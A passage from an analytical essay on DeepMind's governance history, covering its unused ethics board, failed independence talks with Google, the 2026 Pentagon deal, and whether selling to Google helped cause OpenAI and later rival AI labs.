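The public learned of the board from a leak to The Information, a technology news site. The Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?*, written a few weeks after the sale, called the condition the most striking element of the deal. It also reported that James Barrat, who had written a book on the dangers of AI, wanted the board to decide when a system may physically harm people, limit psychological manipulation, and prevent power from becoming too concentrated.

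The ethicist Patrick Lin, quoted in Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind*, thought that an ethics board should only advise, by raising issues that software designers might not consider, whereas Barrat wanted something closer to a regulator. One machine-learning researcher complained to the news site Re/code that the whole idea seemed self-aggrandising, since AI was a very long way from needing ethicists. The agreement Hodson describes would have created a regulator, but only for a technology that did not yet exist.

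Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that the board existed and cited it as one way the company was leading on ethics. But they would not say who was on it, what it discussed or whether it had met. The Guardian asked Google and DeepMind several times and received one answer on the record. A source close to both companies told Hodson that all three founders were members. In April 2019 The Verge reported that DeepMind had still never revealed who sat on the board or what they did. By then the board had not met for more than three and a half years.

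There are good reasons to keep such a board private, since members can speak more freely and campaigners can't target them one at a time. But the secrecy also meant that outsiders couldn't tell the meetings had stopped, so they couldn't complain, and DeepMind kept getting credit for having a board.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The board met on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale, in a conference room next to Musk's office at his rocket company, SpaceX. Metz and colleagues learned this from three people familiar with the meeting. Google sent Larry Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin and its chairman, Eric Schmidt. The guests included Reid Hoffman, who had co-founded the professional network LinkedIn, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival. Musk no longer had a stake in DeepMind, but Page had agreed to make him a member of the board, according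 to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023).

The founders reported that they were pushing ahead with their research and knew it carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He predicted an explosion of disinformation and said that as AI replaced jobs, the public would accuse Google of stealing people's livelihoods. He wanted Google to share its wealth, through a universal basic income, with people who could no longer find work. Musk agreed. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

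Nothing came of the meeting, because the people who owned DeepMind did not see much of a problem and the people who did could not overrule them. Suleyman's choice of subject made this worse. If Hodson's source described the agreement correctly, the board had authority over AGI but not over jobs or Google's profits, so Schmidt and Page could simply disagree. A meeting about how to recognise AGI, or what DeepMind should do as AGI got closer, would at least have dealt with something the board might one day control.

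Musk decided, in coarser words, that the board was worthless. Isaacson places this before Musk's talk with President Obama in May 2015, but that can't be right if the board first met in August. The exact date given by Metz and colleagues is more convincing.

Four months after the meeting, Musk and Hoffman were backing OpenAI. DeepMind could hardly keep briefing a board about its most sensitive work when two of the members were funding a competitor. That conflict of interest explains why the same group never met again, but not why the founders and Google failed to find two replacements. Musk had been a risky choice from the start, since he had tried to stop the sale. The founders presumably wanted him because few people with his influence took the danger so seriously.

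In a 2023 podcast interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Suleyman said that Ord had kept visiting DeepMind almost every week for years. Suleyman valued the visits but added, "I don't think that's a practical oversight mechanism."

### Project Mario: the talks within Google

In the summer of 2015 Google reorganised itself under a new parent company, Alphabet, which would also own a number of smaller businesses, each with its own management. DeepMind's founders could now make a definite request, that DeepMind become one of these businesses with its own board. The talks, which DeepMind called Project Mario, lasted until 2019, and Mallaby's book gives an inside account of them.

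The first idea was the 3-3-3 board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If each company's members voted together, either side would have needed two of the three independents to reach a majority of five. This would have been a stronger safeguard than the ethics board, because directors decide a company's budget, contracts and leadership every year, whether or not AGI has arrived.

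Much would still have depended on who chose the independent members and who could remove them. Funding mattered even more. If the board had voted six to three against something Alphabet wanted, Alphabet could have accepted the vote and then cut DeepMind's budget. No arrangement of board seats could have prevented that if Alphabet provided all of DeepMind's funding.

By 2016 the two sides had a term sheet, a short and usually non-binding document that lists the main points of a deal before lawyers write the contract. The deal fell through because Sundar Pichai refused it. Pichai had become Google's chief executive in the reorganisation, and in 2016 he told shareholders that the world was moving from "mobile first" to "AI first". His refusal made sense from his position, because Google had bought DeepMind and was covering its losses, while the founders were asking for the right to turn Google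 down.

### Project Mario: the plan to leave

The founders then planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors and leave Google. Axios, reporting on Mallaby's book, says that Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Hoffman to pledge $1 billion of it. Hoffman had earlier attended the SpaceX meeting as a guest of DeepMind's board and then backed DeepMind's rival.

DeepMind cost about £336 million, or roughly $430 million, to run in 2017, based on adding its loss to its revenue from other Alphabet companies. At that rate, Hoffman's money would have lasted a little over two years and the full $5 billion between eleven and twelve years. That is a generous budget for a research laboratory, but it would have been less generous for one that had to rent its own computers and keep up with Google.

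Getting Google's consent was a bigger obstacle than money, because Google owned DeepMind's shares and could refuse to sell them at any price. Without that consent, the founders could only resign, take as many researchers as would follow them, and start again without DeepMind's code or name. Their bargaining strength therefore came from the threat of a mass resignation.

Metz and colleagues write that when the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised salaries and stock awards for them and their staff, and everyone stayed. A source close to the company told Hodson that Alphabet had also delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payment from the sale. Hodson estimates Hassabis's share at about £100 million.

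The founders took Google's money but kept negotiating for two more years, which counts against the criticism that Google bought them off. The raises probably did more to weaken their support among researchers. A researcher who has just received a large award of Google stock has a good reason not to follow his boss to a start-up, even if he agrees with him about AGI.

### Project Mario: the last plan and its collapse

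Under a plan drawn up in 2018, Google would have loosened its control of DeepMind but given it $15 billion in funding. That would have lasted almost 35 years at DeepMind's 2017 rate of spending, but only about thirteen months at the rate OpenAI expects to lose money in 2026. The funding might therefore not have kept DeepMind independent for good.

Suleyman was probably referring to this stage of the talks when he described a "global interest company" to 80,000 Hours. He said it was to be a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form common among charities, which has no shareholders to demand a profit. The law would have required its directors to consider everyone their decisions affected. Its charter would have included an ethics and safety mission for the development of AGI, and it could have spent a large part of its income on scientific and social projects.

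During these talks, Google showed how easily it could take back part of DeepMind. Suleyman had set up a health division in 2016 with a panel of outside reviewers, and had promised that nobody would ever link patients' data to Google's accounts or products. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the division. According to Hodson, DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind replied that no contracts would move without the partners' consent.

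Mike Bracken had already resigned from the review panel in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that he left because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give its members the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's chairman, Julian Huppert, defended it by saying that members could speak publicly about what they found. The same could not be said of the ethics board. If Bracken's account is true, Suleyman refused to give a panel he controlled the kind of authority he was seeking from Google.

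Suleyman blames the end of Project Mario on the failure of an outside council that Google announced in the spring of 2019 to advise it on AI. He had spent two years working to create the council. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and many people objected to her past remarks about gay and transgender people. Other members resigned, and Google cancelled the council after barely more than a week, as Piper (2019) reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*. By Suleyman's account, this gave Alphabet's managers "cold feet", and they asked why they should invite the same trouble with DeepMind.

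The council's failure may have been the final push, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Pichai had turned down an earlier version of the plan well before the council became public. The council was also a poor comparison for the plan. By Suleyman's own description, it could not block a technology and saw only what Google chose to show it. It failed because of a quarrel over its membership, not because outsiders had misused real powers. But an executive who already disliked the idea of giving DeepMind away would have found it a convenient example.

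According to Mallaby, the plan collapsed in 2019, but this was reported later. In May 2021, The Verge's article *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* summarised a report by Parmy Olson of The Wall Street Journal. Olson reported that Google had ended the negotiations and that a council made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The founders had been promised independent oversight in 2014.

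Lawyers and bankers had worked on the project for three years, but it probably never had much chance, because the founders had given up their best bargaining position when they sold the company. In 2013 they could still have refused to sell unless Google accepted a board with power over ordinary decisions. After the sale they could only make requests or threaten to resign.

### Trust in place of structures

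Hassabis came to think that the effort had been misdirected. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he said, and he decided to put the energy that had gone into negotiating with Google into building trust with its leaders. He thought that if they trusted him and included him in important decisions, he could do more good than a board of outsiders.

OpenAI's experience gives him some support. In November 2023 its board of directors dismissed Altman, as it had full legal authority to do. Investors objected, most of the staff threatened to follow him, and after five days the board agreed to reinstate him. Even a board with full legal authority can be forced to back down by investors and staff, and the ethics board had far less power.

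But Hassabis reached this view after losing a long fight for a governance structure, when he needed a reason to stay. Unlike a contract, trust also depends on particular people staying in charge, and Page handed over the running of Alphabet to Pichai in December 2019. The ban on military use would soon be a good test of whether trust could replace a contract, because keeping that promise was about to conflict with Google's interests.

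### The end of the weapons pledge

For some years the founders' second condition looked secure, and Google extended it. In 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and certain kinds of surveillance for the whole company. The same year DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed a public pledge not to help develop or support the use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

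In February 2025 Google removed the exclusions from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. This position is the opposite of the condition he had set in 2014, though it is defensible and many people hold it sincerely.

A contract followed in April 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, it lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement rules out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but Google has no right to control or veto lawful uses. OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), a summary in a database of AI incidents, describes the deal as having no restrictions on these uses.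 The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, because Google can't enforce the limits or inspect the networks and so must rely on the Pentagon to follow them.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, a campaign he describes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. More than 250 colleagues signed a petition he organised asking Dean to oppose the deal. He also wrote a 25-page proposal with alternative contract terms and ways to oversee the Pentagon's use of the models. As a last attempt, he wrote to Hassabis, who told him to send the proposal to two senior policy staff. In his newsletter, turntrout, he writes that they let it "wilt unattended" until Google had signed. Turner resigned, and he accused Hassabis of helping to remove one of DeepMind's principles and then claiming that they had not changed.

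Turner's account is angry, and he can't know what Hassabis said to Pichai in private. Google was also under heavy pressure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and that when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products. But Anthropic's refusal shows that a company could say no and survive, at least for the months that followed. Hassabis no longer had his own company, so he couldn't refuse the terms himself.

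It is uncertain whether Google broke the 2014 agreement. The ban covered DeepMind's technology, and since DeepMind merged with Google Brain in 2023, it has been hard to say which parts of Gemini are DeepMind's. Google's lawyers could argue that the ban no longer applied to anything. If so, the founders had not protected their condition against something as ordinary as a reorganisation by the parent company.

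In August 2026 Hassabis handed over daily control of the laboratory, writing that he wanted to "help influence what is to come". Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) notes that the change came after a surge of protest from DeepMind's employees. On the same day Dean left to start an independent company, with Google as an investor and supplier of computing power. He said that outside Google he could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. By resigning, Dean gained roughly the independence that DeepMind's founders had failed to win in years of negotiation, though for a new company rather than for DeepMind.

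### What a failed safeguard does for blame

Three hypothetical landlords each have a house burn down with tenants inside. The first had fitted and tested good smoke alarms, but a hidden defect kept them silent, and nobody would blame him much. The second worried about fire and bought alarms, but never checked that they had batteries. He deserves real blame, though less than if he had done nothing because he did not care. The third screwed empty plastic cases to the ceiling to satisfy an inspector. He is worse than a landlord with no alarms, because his tenants believed they were safe.

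The ethics board could likewise have been a sincere precaution that failed through bad luck, a negligent one that lacked enforceable powers, or a cover for a sale the founders wanted anyway.

People who suspect the board was a cover can point out that it made the sale look responsible and probably helped DeepMind recruit scientists who were uneasy about working for Google. The academic Ben Wagner told The Verge that non-binding ethics principles let companies call an issue important and then carry on with "whatever it is they were doing beforehand". DeepMind's founders did carry on, and when Hodson asked about the agreement in 2019, the company replied that ethics oversight had been "a priority for us from the earliest days", but did not mention that the board had met only once.

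Yet the founders gave up too much for the board for it to have been mainly a cover. They turned down a bigger payout from Facebook, which would not accept their conditions. They also left the board out of the announcement of the sale, which would have made little sense if it was meant for show. When the board failed, they spent years on Project Mario, at some risk to their positions, rather than let the matter drop. By 2019 DeepMind was misleading people by letting them believe the safeguard still worked, but that doesn't show that the founders were insincere in 2014.

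The founders' best defence is that they were unlucky. Most founders who sell to Google ask for no such safeguards, but they hired senior barristers and got a signed contract. Few people had tried to bind a giant company in this way, so they had no model to copy. They could not have known that two of the board's guests would finance a competitor within months, or that Page would hand Alphabet to someone less sympathetic.

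The main faults were visible in 2014, which weakens this defence. Anyone reading the agreement could have asked who would decide that AGI had arrived, what would happen if the board did not meet, and who would take Google to court. These are routine questions in drafting a contract, and the founders had excellent lawyers. Hassabis had also heard Musk's warning about Page. There is no sign that Google prevented a second meeting of the board. All three founders were apparently members, and they let it lapse.

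A precaution reduces blame by about as much as a careful person would have expected it to reduce the danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that selling to Google added ten percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and that a working board would have removed half of that. If the founders had good reason to think the board had an 80% chance of working, they could expect it to remove four points. If a careful reading of the agreement would have put the chance at 10%, they could expect it to remove only half a point. The founders may have sincerely believed the chance was around 80%, but the defects in the agreement suggest that they should have put it closer to 10%.

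So the board was most likely a sincere precaution that the founders designed carelessly. Their motives were better than those of people who sell without considering safety, which somewhat reduces their blame for the sale. But the reduction is limited, because the board was also part of the reason they sold. They had refused a buyer who would not promise one, so Google's promise, which they trusted without checking that the board would work, removed an objection that might otherwise have kept DeepMind independent for longer.

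The agreement also becomes a weaker defence of the founders over time. In January 2014 they could reasonably say that they expected the board to work. By the end of 2015 they knew that it did not, but for the next few years they could say that they were trying to replace it. Neither defence held after 2019, and Hassabis and Legg went on building towards AGI without any limit they could enforce on their owner's power over them.

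## Whether these choices brought rival labs into existence

The case for blame assumes that the founders' acts helped to cause an AI race, which requires rivals. Facebook announced an AI laboratory in December 2013, a few weeks before Google bought DeepMind, and Musk and Altman launched OpenAI two years later. Both laboratories started after DeepMind did, but that alone doesn't show that its founders had much to do with either.

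### Two tests of causation

People usually judge causes by the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. A driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist, for example, caused the accident if the cyclist would otherwise have crossed safely.

The but-for test fails when an outcome has more causes than it needed. Suppose a footbridge breaks under any load above 250 kilograms, and four people weighing 100 kilograms each step onto it together. The bridge would still have broken if any one of them had stayed off, so the test implies that none of them caused it to break, even though their combined weight did.

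Richard Wright, an American law professor, proposed a test in 1985 that handles such cases. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, he built on work by H. L. A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J. L. Mackie, and defined a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). This means an act is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough for the outcome. Any three of the walkers, together with the weak bridge, are such a set. If one of the three were removed, the rest of the set would not be enough, so every walker is a cause. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, called Wright's work the most successful and influential in its area in recent years. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, treat the but-for test as a special case that works only when an outcome has no surplus causes.

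Many things count as causes under Wright's test. OpenAI needed donors, fast computer chips and researchers willing to change jobs, and each was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient to produce it. Wright and Puppe trace this way of thinking to Arthur Schopenhauer and John Stuart Mill, who held that the cause of an event is, strictly speaking, the whole set of conditions, though people usually pick out one or two. It is therefore fairly easy to show that DeepMind was among the causes of a rival, but a critic also needs to show that it made a large difference.

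Wright and Puppe distinguish whether an act caused a harm from whether the harm would almost certainly have come anyway from an innocent source. If it would have, that can limit the person's legal responsibility, but their act may still have been a cause. So DeepMind could have helped cause OpenAI even if another company would soon have provoked a similar rival.

### Facebook's laboratory

Zuckerberg hired Yann LeCun after Hassabis turned him down. LeCun, a professor at New York University, had invented convolutional neural networks, a design that is especially good at identifying images. On 9 December 2013 Facebook announced that he would head a new AI centre in partnership with the university. According to *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab (Update)* (2013), the company wanted to use its enormous stock of data.

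Facebook was building an AI laboratory before it hired LeCun, although the order of events makes it look as though Hassabis's refusal created the laboratory. Popular Science's *Inside Facebook’s artificial intelligence lab* describes engineers at Facebook experimenting with convolutional networks, and Zuckerberg recruiting Marc'Aurelio Ranzato from Google Brain before he approached LeCun. Business Insider's *Facebook Has A New Artificial Intelligence Unit* quotes Zuckerberg telling investors in October 2013 that the company had formed an AI group in September to do "world-class artificial intelligence research".

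The group had just eight people, who had only recently started work, according to a report that September in MIT Technology Review, which Jerz quotes in *Facebook Chases Google's Deep Learning with New Research Group* and Salon (2013) reprinted. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, hoped they could improve the news feed, where the existing software cut about 1,500 possible updates for an average user to between 30 and 60. An engineering manager said in the same report that the group would also do more general research and publish it.

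Some of this may still have been a response to Hassabis. He met Zuckerberg partly to improve his terms with Google, so he probably turned Zuckerberg down after June 2013, possibly before September. But Facebook had been pursuing DeepMind since late 2012, so it already wanted an AI laboratory before he refused, and Zuckerberg had the money to build one.

Facebook would have had a serious AI laboratory by 2014 even if Hassabis had accepted its offer, because DeepMind would have been that laboratory. His refusal may well have been necessary for LeCun to end up running Facebook's laboratory, since the company would have needed him less if it had owned DeepMind. Whether Facebook had a serious laboratory matters more for the race than who ran it. Google already had Hinton and Google Brain, so both companies would have had strong teams whichever of them bought DeepMind.

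DeepMind's founding could have given Zuckerberg the idea for an AI lab, but the competition for researchers that followed Hinton's success in 2012 is a more likely cause. The press treated Facebook's move as a response to Google. Business Insider's *Facebook Just Hired A Man Who Teaches Computers To Think* noted that Google had hired Hinton in March and counted LeCun's hiring as a win for Facebook. DeepMind's fundraising had little to do with it, except that the money allowed Hassabis to refuse Zuckerberg's offer.

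In 2013 Facebook was competing for researchers more than for AGI. Zuckerberg later dismissed fears of dangerous AI as far-fetched, so he was not trying to keep AGI away from a careless owner. Facebook's AI lab is weak evidence against DeepMind's founders, because it would very probably have opened without them.

### From the sale to OpenAI

OpenAI's founders said in their emails whom they feared. The emails, which show the idea for OpenAI taking shape during 2015, became public through Musk's lawsuit and in posts that OpenAI published in its defence.

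Musk first tried other ways of dealing with Google. After the sale he held a series of dinners on how to counter the company and promote AI safety, with guests including Thiel and Hoffman, according to Isaacson's biography, which Greenspun quotes in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (2023). In May 2015 Musk met President Obama alone and suggested regulation. He came away thinking that Obama understood the danger but would not act on it. The account of this meeting depends on Musk's word. When he repeated it in court in 2026, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*.

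Altman was then running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. On the evening of 25 May 2015 he emailed Musk to say he had concluded that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a Manhattan Project for AI, the comparison Hassabis had used when describing DeepMind to Musk. Altman thought he could recruit many of the fifty best people in the field. He proposed that a non-profit hold the technology for the world and that the staff earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

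By 24 June Altman had planned a laboratory that would begin with seven to ten people. Its mission would be to create the first general AI and use it to give individuals more power, and safety would be a basic requirement. He proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires govern the laboratory. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

Musk and Altman had settled on a rival laboratory seven weeks before DeepMind's ethics board met at SpaceX, so the meeting cannot have given them the idea, though it may have strengthened their decision. Wright, in *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability*, explains that an absence can contribute to a result when it causes the failure of a process that would have prevented that result. A board that Musk trusted might have persuaded him to work through DeepMind, but he thought this one was worthless. He had agreed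 to Altman's plan before he could have known that, however, so the board's weakness was at most a reason to keep to the plan.

### DeepMind's offers to OpenAI's recruits

OpenAI publicly announced its launch on 11 December 2015. That morning, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to try to kill the new laboratory, and that its people had been cornering researchers at a machine learning conference. He asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman once told Elon Musk he worried Google Deepmind was trying* (2024). Brockman wrote in a later email that OpenAI had first offered its founding staff $175,000 each, then added $100,000 the day after the launch and asked them to promise to ignore other offers.

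Altman was passing on a rumour, and he wanted Musk's approval to spend more, so DeepMind may have been less aggressive than he made it sound. The only DeepMind offer Brockman mentioned was for $250,000 a year in total, with some room to negotiate. Facebook had told another recruit it would pay about $1.25 million. But OpenAI's founders believed from the first day that they were competing with DeepMind, and they acted on that belief.

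Musk's emails over the next few months, which OpenAI has published, show that his fear of DeepMind made him want OpenAI to move faster. In February 2016 he put DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" within two or three years at between 10% and 50%. He wanted to give OpenAI "a high sense of urgency" and thought it had to achieve something significant within six to nine months. A few days later he wrote that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". His estimate of DeepMind's chances turned out to be much too high, and he admitted that he would rather overestimate competitors than underestimate them.

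This shows what OpenAI's founders felt after they started the lab, but it is less useful for explaining why they started it. An email Musk wrote in April 2016 is a better guide. A journalist had asked for his reaction to Zuckerberg, who was calling fears of AI hysterical. Musk wrote to an aide that the power of AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." He knew his answer might appear in print, but he wrote it only months after the founding and years before he sued OpenAI.

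By 2018 Musk was worried about Google as a whole. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, sent him figures showing that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading conference, while the top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. Musk concluded that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and could compete only by joining Tesla. OpenAI's other leaders refused, and he left that February. According to OpenAI (2024), he said that Google and DeepMind needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself.

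### Larry Page's insult and the 2026 trial

Musk gave a simpler explanation to a jury in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026. He said OpenAI existed because Page had called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that he placed the conversation in 2015. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) reports that Musk said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk said he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and decided it was an open-source non-profit.

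Musk and Page certainly quarrelled. Metz and colleagues describe other guests at the party gathering to listen. Musk told the story in May 2023, before he sued, so he did not invent the quarrel for the jury. Fortune (2023) reported that he called Page "quite cavalier" about the danger and the insult the last straw. But he had started a company to compete with OpenAI two months earlier, so he already had reasons to present himself as its wronged founder.

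The dates make the quarrel a poor explanation of OpenAI's origin, though. If it happened in July 2015, the later date, Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan. If it happened in 2013, the earlier one, it may help explain why Musk tried to buy DeepMind, but not why he waited until 2015 to start a laboratory. The friendship also seems to have survived the insult, because Musk testified that Page stopped speaking to him only after he had recruited Sutskever from Google. Page's remark summed up what Musk disliked about Google's control of AI, and Musk probably came to remember it as the origin of OpenAI.

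Musk was suing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft for abandoning a charitable mission, so it also helped his case to tell the jury that he had wanted a charity from the start, for the sake of humanity. His emails don't fit that account neatly. In November 2015 he told Altman that the proposed structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it would probably be better. In January 2016 Sutskever told him that OpenAI could stop sharing its science as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied, "Yup". He testified that he "came up with the idea" for OpenAI, but Altman proposed the laboratory in the email of May 2015.

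OpenAI's lawyer Savitt suggested in cross-examination that Musk's concern about safety grew whenever someone else was in charge. In his opening statement, he told the jury that Musk ultimately cared about winning the AI race with Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). The two sides disagreed about whether Musk had wanted to protect humanity or to win, but both presented OpenAI as his attempt to compete with Google. Since they disputed almost everything else, their agreement on this point is good evidence that Google's lead was one reason OpenAI was founded.

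The verdict in Musk's lawsuit adds no evidence on this point, because the jurors did not have to decide why anyone had founded OpenAI. In May 2026 they found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case on that ground, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Musk has said he will appeal.

### Other reasons for founding OpenAI

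Musk may simply have wanted a laboratory of his own. He had tried and failed to buy DeepMind, and in 2017 he asked for a majority of OpenAI's shares, initial control of its board and the post of chief executive. On this view, he backed OpenAI because he could not have DeepMind, and his talk of safety made that motive look respectable. OpenAI's founding would still be linked to DeepMind, because Musk lost DeepMind when its founders sold it to Google.

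Altman's ambition is an explanation that depends less on DeepMind. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They wrote this during a fight over control, but they had worked closely with him for nearly two years. Someone that ambitious might have started an AI laboratory no matter who owned DeepMind, because the field was becoming important and he could recruit good people.

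Even so, Altman needed Musk, who recruited Sutskever and told Brockman to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Musk promised to cover whatever other donors did not. By OpenAI's count, he gave less than $45 million and others gave more than $90 million, but his name and his promise were there at the start, when OpenAI had nothing else to show. Altman had opened with the danger of Google getting there first. Google's lead helped to cause OpenAI either way, through Altman if he believed this argument, or through Musk if Altman chose it because he knew it would work on him.

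Page's opinions about machines replacing people would have worried Musk in any case, since the two had been close friends and often argued about AI. But such opinions are more alarming in someone who controls a laboratory trying to build those machines. Page already had Google Brain in 2013, but buying DeepMind gave him a group whose declared purpose was AGI and whose leader had warned Musk about it.

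The non-profit form does more to explain why researchers joined. Many of them could have earned much more elsewhere. One candidate was making $800,000 a year at Facebook, mostly in shares, when Brockman was offering new staff a salary of $175,000 and a bonus worth $125,000. OpenAI promised them open research, no shareholders to satisfy and a good cause. On the day of the launch, Altman reported that staff were joking that DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. That joke would have been much harder to make about a small, independent DeepMind whose founders also said they were working for humanity. By selling to Google, Hassabis and his colleagues made it easier for OpenAI to present itself as different.

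### From OpenAI to Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic's link to DeepMind is less direct than OpenAI's, because its founders came from OpenAI. Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that they left because they had lost trust in Altman's leadership, according to The News International. Musk had left OpenAI's board well before they did and was still feuding with Altman, so he is not the best witness, but his account fits with their wish for more attention to safety. If DeepMind's founders had a part in OpenAI's existence, they also had some part in Anthropic's, since the quarrel would not have happened without OpenAI. But the immediate cause was a disagreement among people who did not work for DeepMind's founders.

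xAI came from a similar distrust of OpenAI. Musk started it in March 2023, by OpenAI's account, and unveiled it that July, a few months after he had called for a pause in AI development. He recruited some of its staff from DeepMind and Microsoft, as Fortune (2023) reported. He said that it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, and that the safest AI would be one that was as curious and truth-seeking as possible, in remarks that a second article by Fortune (2023) quotes. He also feared that Microsoft had more control over OpenAI than its leaders realised. The judge in his lawsuit found it "ironic" that someone so worried about extinction was building a company in the same field. Eight years after OpenAI's founding, Musk was using the argument for OpenAI against OpenAI.

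In July 2026 Musk conceded that his plan had backfired. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that early that month he wrote that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's, and that he had been wrong about the company. Two weeks later he told The Economist that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which he said then had more or less a monopoly on AI. He added that Anthropic had come out of OpenAI and was now in the lead, and that these actions had produced "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention" (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026).

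This is more believable than his testimony in April, because he was admitting a mistake instead of accusing someone else of one. But he immediately added that all roads seemed to lead to faster AI, and that he could either be sad about it or join in. If nothing can slow AI down, nobody is much to blame for speeding it up, and that includes him as the owner of xAI. So his conclusion that it was bound to happen is less reliable than his account of what happened after 2015.

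### The act with the strongest link

Of the founders' choices, starting DeepMind was the one OpenAI most clearly depended on, since without the company they would have had nothing to finance or sell. An OpenAI might still have appeared in some form without DeepMind, but probably not in December 2015 with Musk behind it. Still, the founding did not make such a rival likely, and hardly anything in 2010 pointed to one. Musk had not met Hassabis, Google had not shown any interest in the company, and Altman was running a start-up that had nothing to do with AI.

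DeepMind's fundraising contributed to the creation of rival labs mainly by bringing Hassabis and Musk together. What Musk learned mattered much more than the $5 million he invested, because once frightened, he could have backed a rival just as easily without owning shares in DeepMind. The size of the last funding round also made little difference to his reaction, since he would have objected to Google buying DeepMind even if it had raised less money.

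Whether OpenAI would have existed without the sale depends on what DeepMind's founders would have done instead. If they had stayed independent, Musk would still have owned 3% of a company that needed money, and he could have asked for more influence in exchange for investing his millions there. He disliked Hassabis's ambitions, so he might eventually have backed a competitor, but he would have had much less reason to do so in 2015. If they had sold to Musk, he would not have needed OpenAI. A sale to Facebook is harder to judge, because evidence filed before the trial showed that Musk and Altman wanted to build AI more responsibly than either Zuckerberg or Page. They might have founded much the same lab to compete with Facebook instead of Google.

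A defender of the sale could answer that Google Brain alone would have frightened Musk and Altman enough to start a rival lab. Altman wrote about Google and did not mention DeepMind. Google also owed little of its computing advantage to DeepMind. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 of the specialised chips used to train neural networks, while DeepMind had rented 5,000 from it to build AlphaGo. If the defender is right, the sale fails the but-for test. It would still be a cause under Wright's test, for the same reason that each walker helped to break the bridge. Google's control of DeepMind, together with Musk's fear and money, Altman's organising and a group of willing researchers, would have been enough without Google Brain.

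The defender's answer is also hard to reconcile with what Musk did. Google Brain and Hinton's team were already at Google in 2013, and Musk did not start a laboratory to oppose them. He tried to stop DeepMind's sale, began holding dinners about countering Google after it went through, and in 2016 wrote about DeepMind as the opponent that might beat him. Before January 2014, the group that alarmed him most was separate from the company with the most computers. DeepMind's founders combined the two by selling to Google, and sixteen months later Musk and Altman were discussing a rival.

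The sale therefore has the strongest causal link to a rival laboratory, OpenAI. Musk and Altman's later decision to found OpenAI led more directly to the race, so that decision, more than the sale, could be said to have started it. But DeepMind's founders very probably helped cause a race by selling to Google, and that is enough for the first premise.

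## Whether a race would have come without DeepMind

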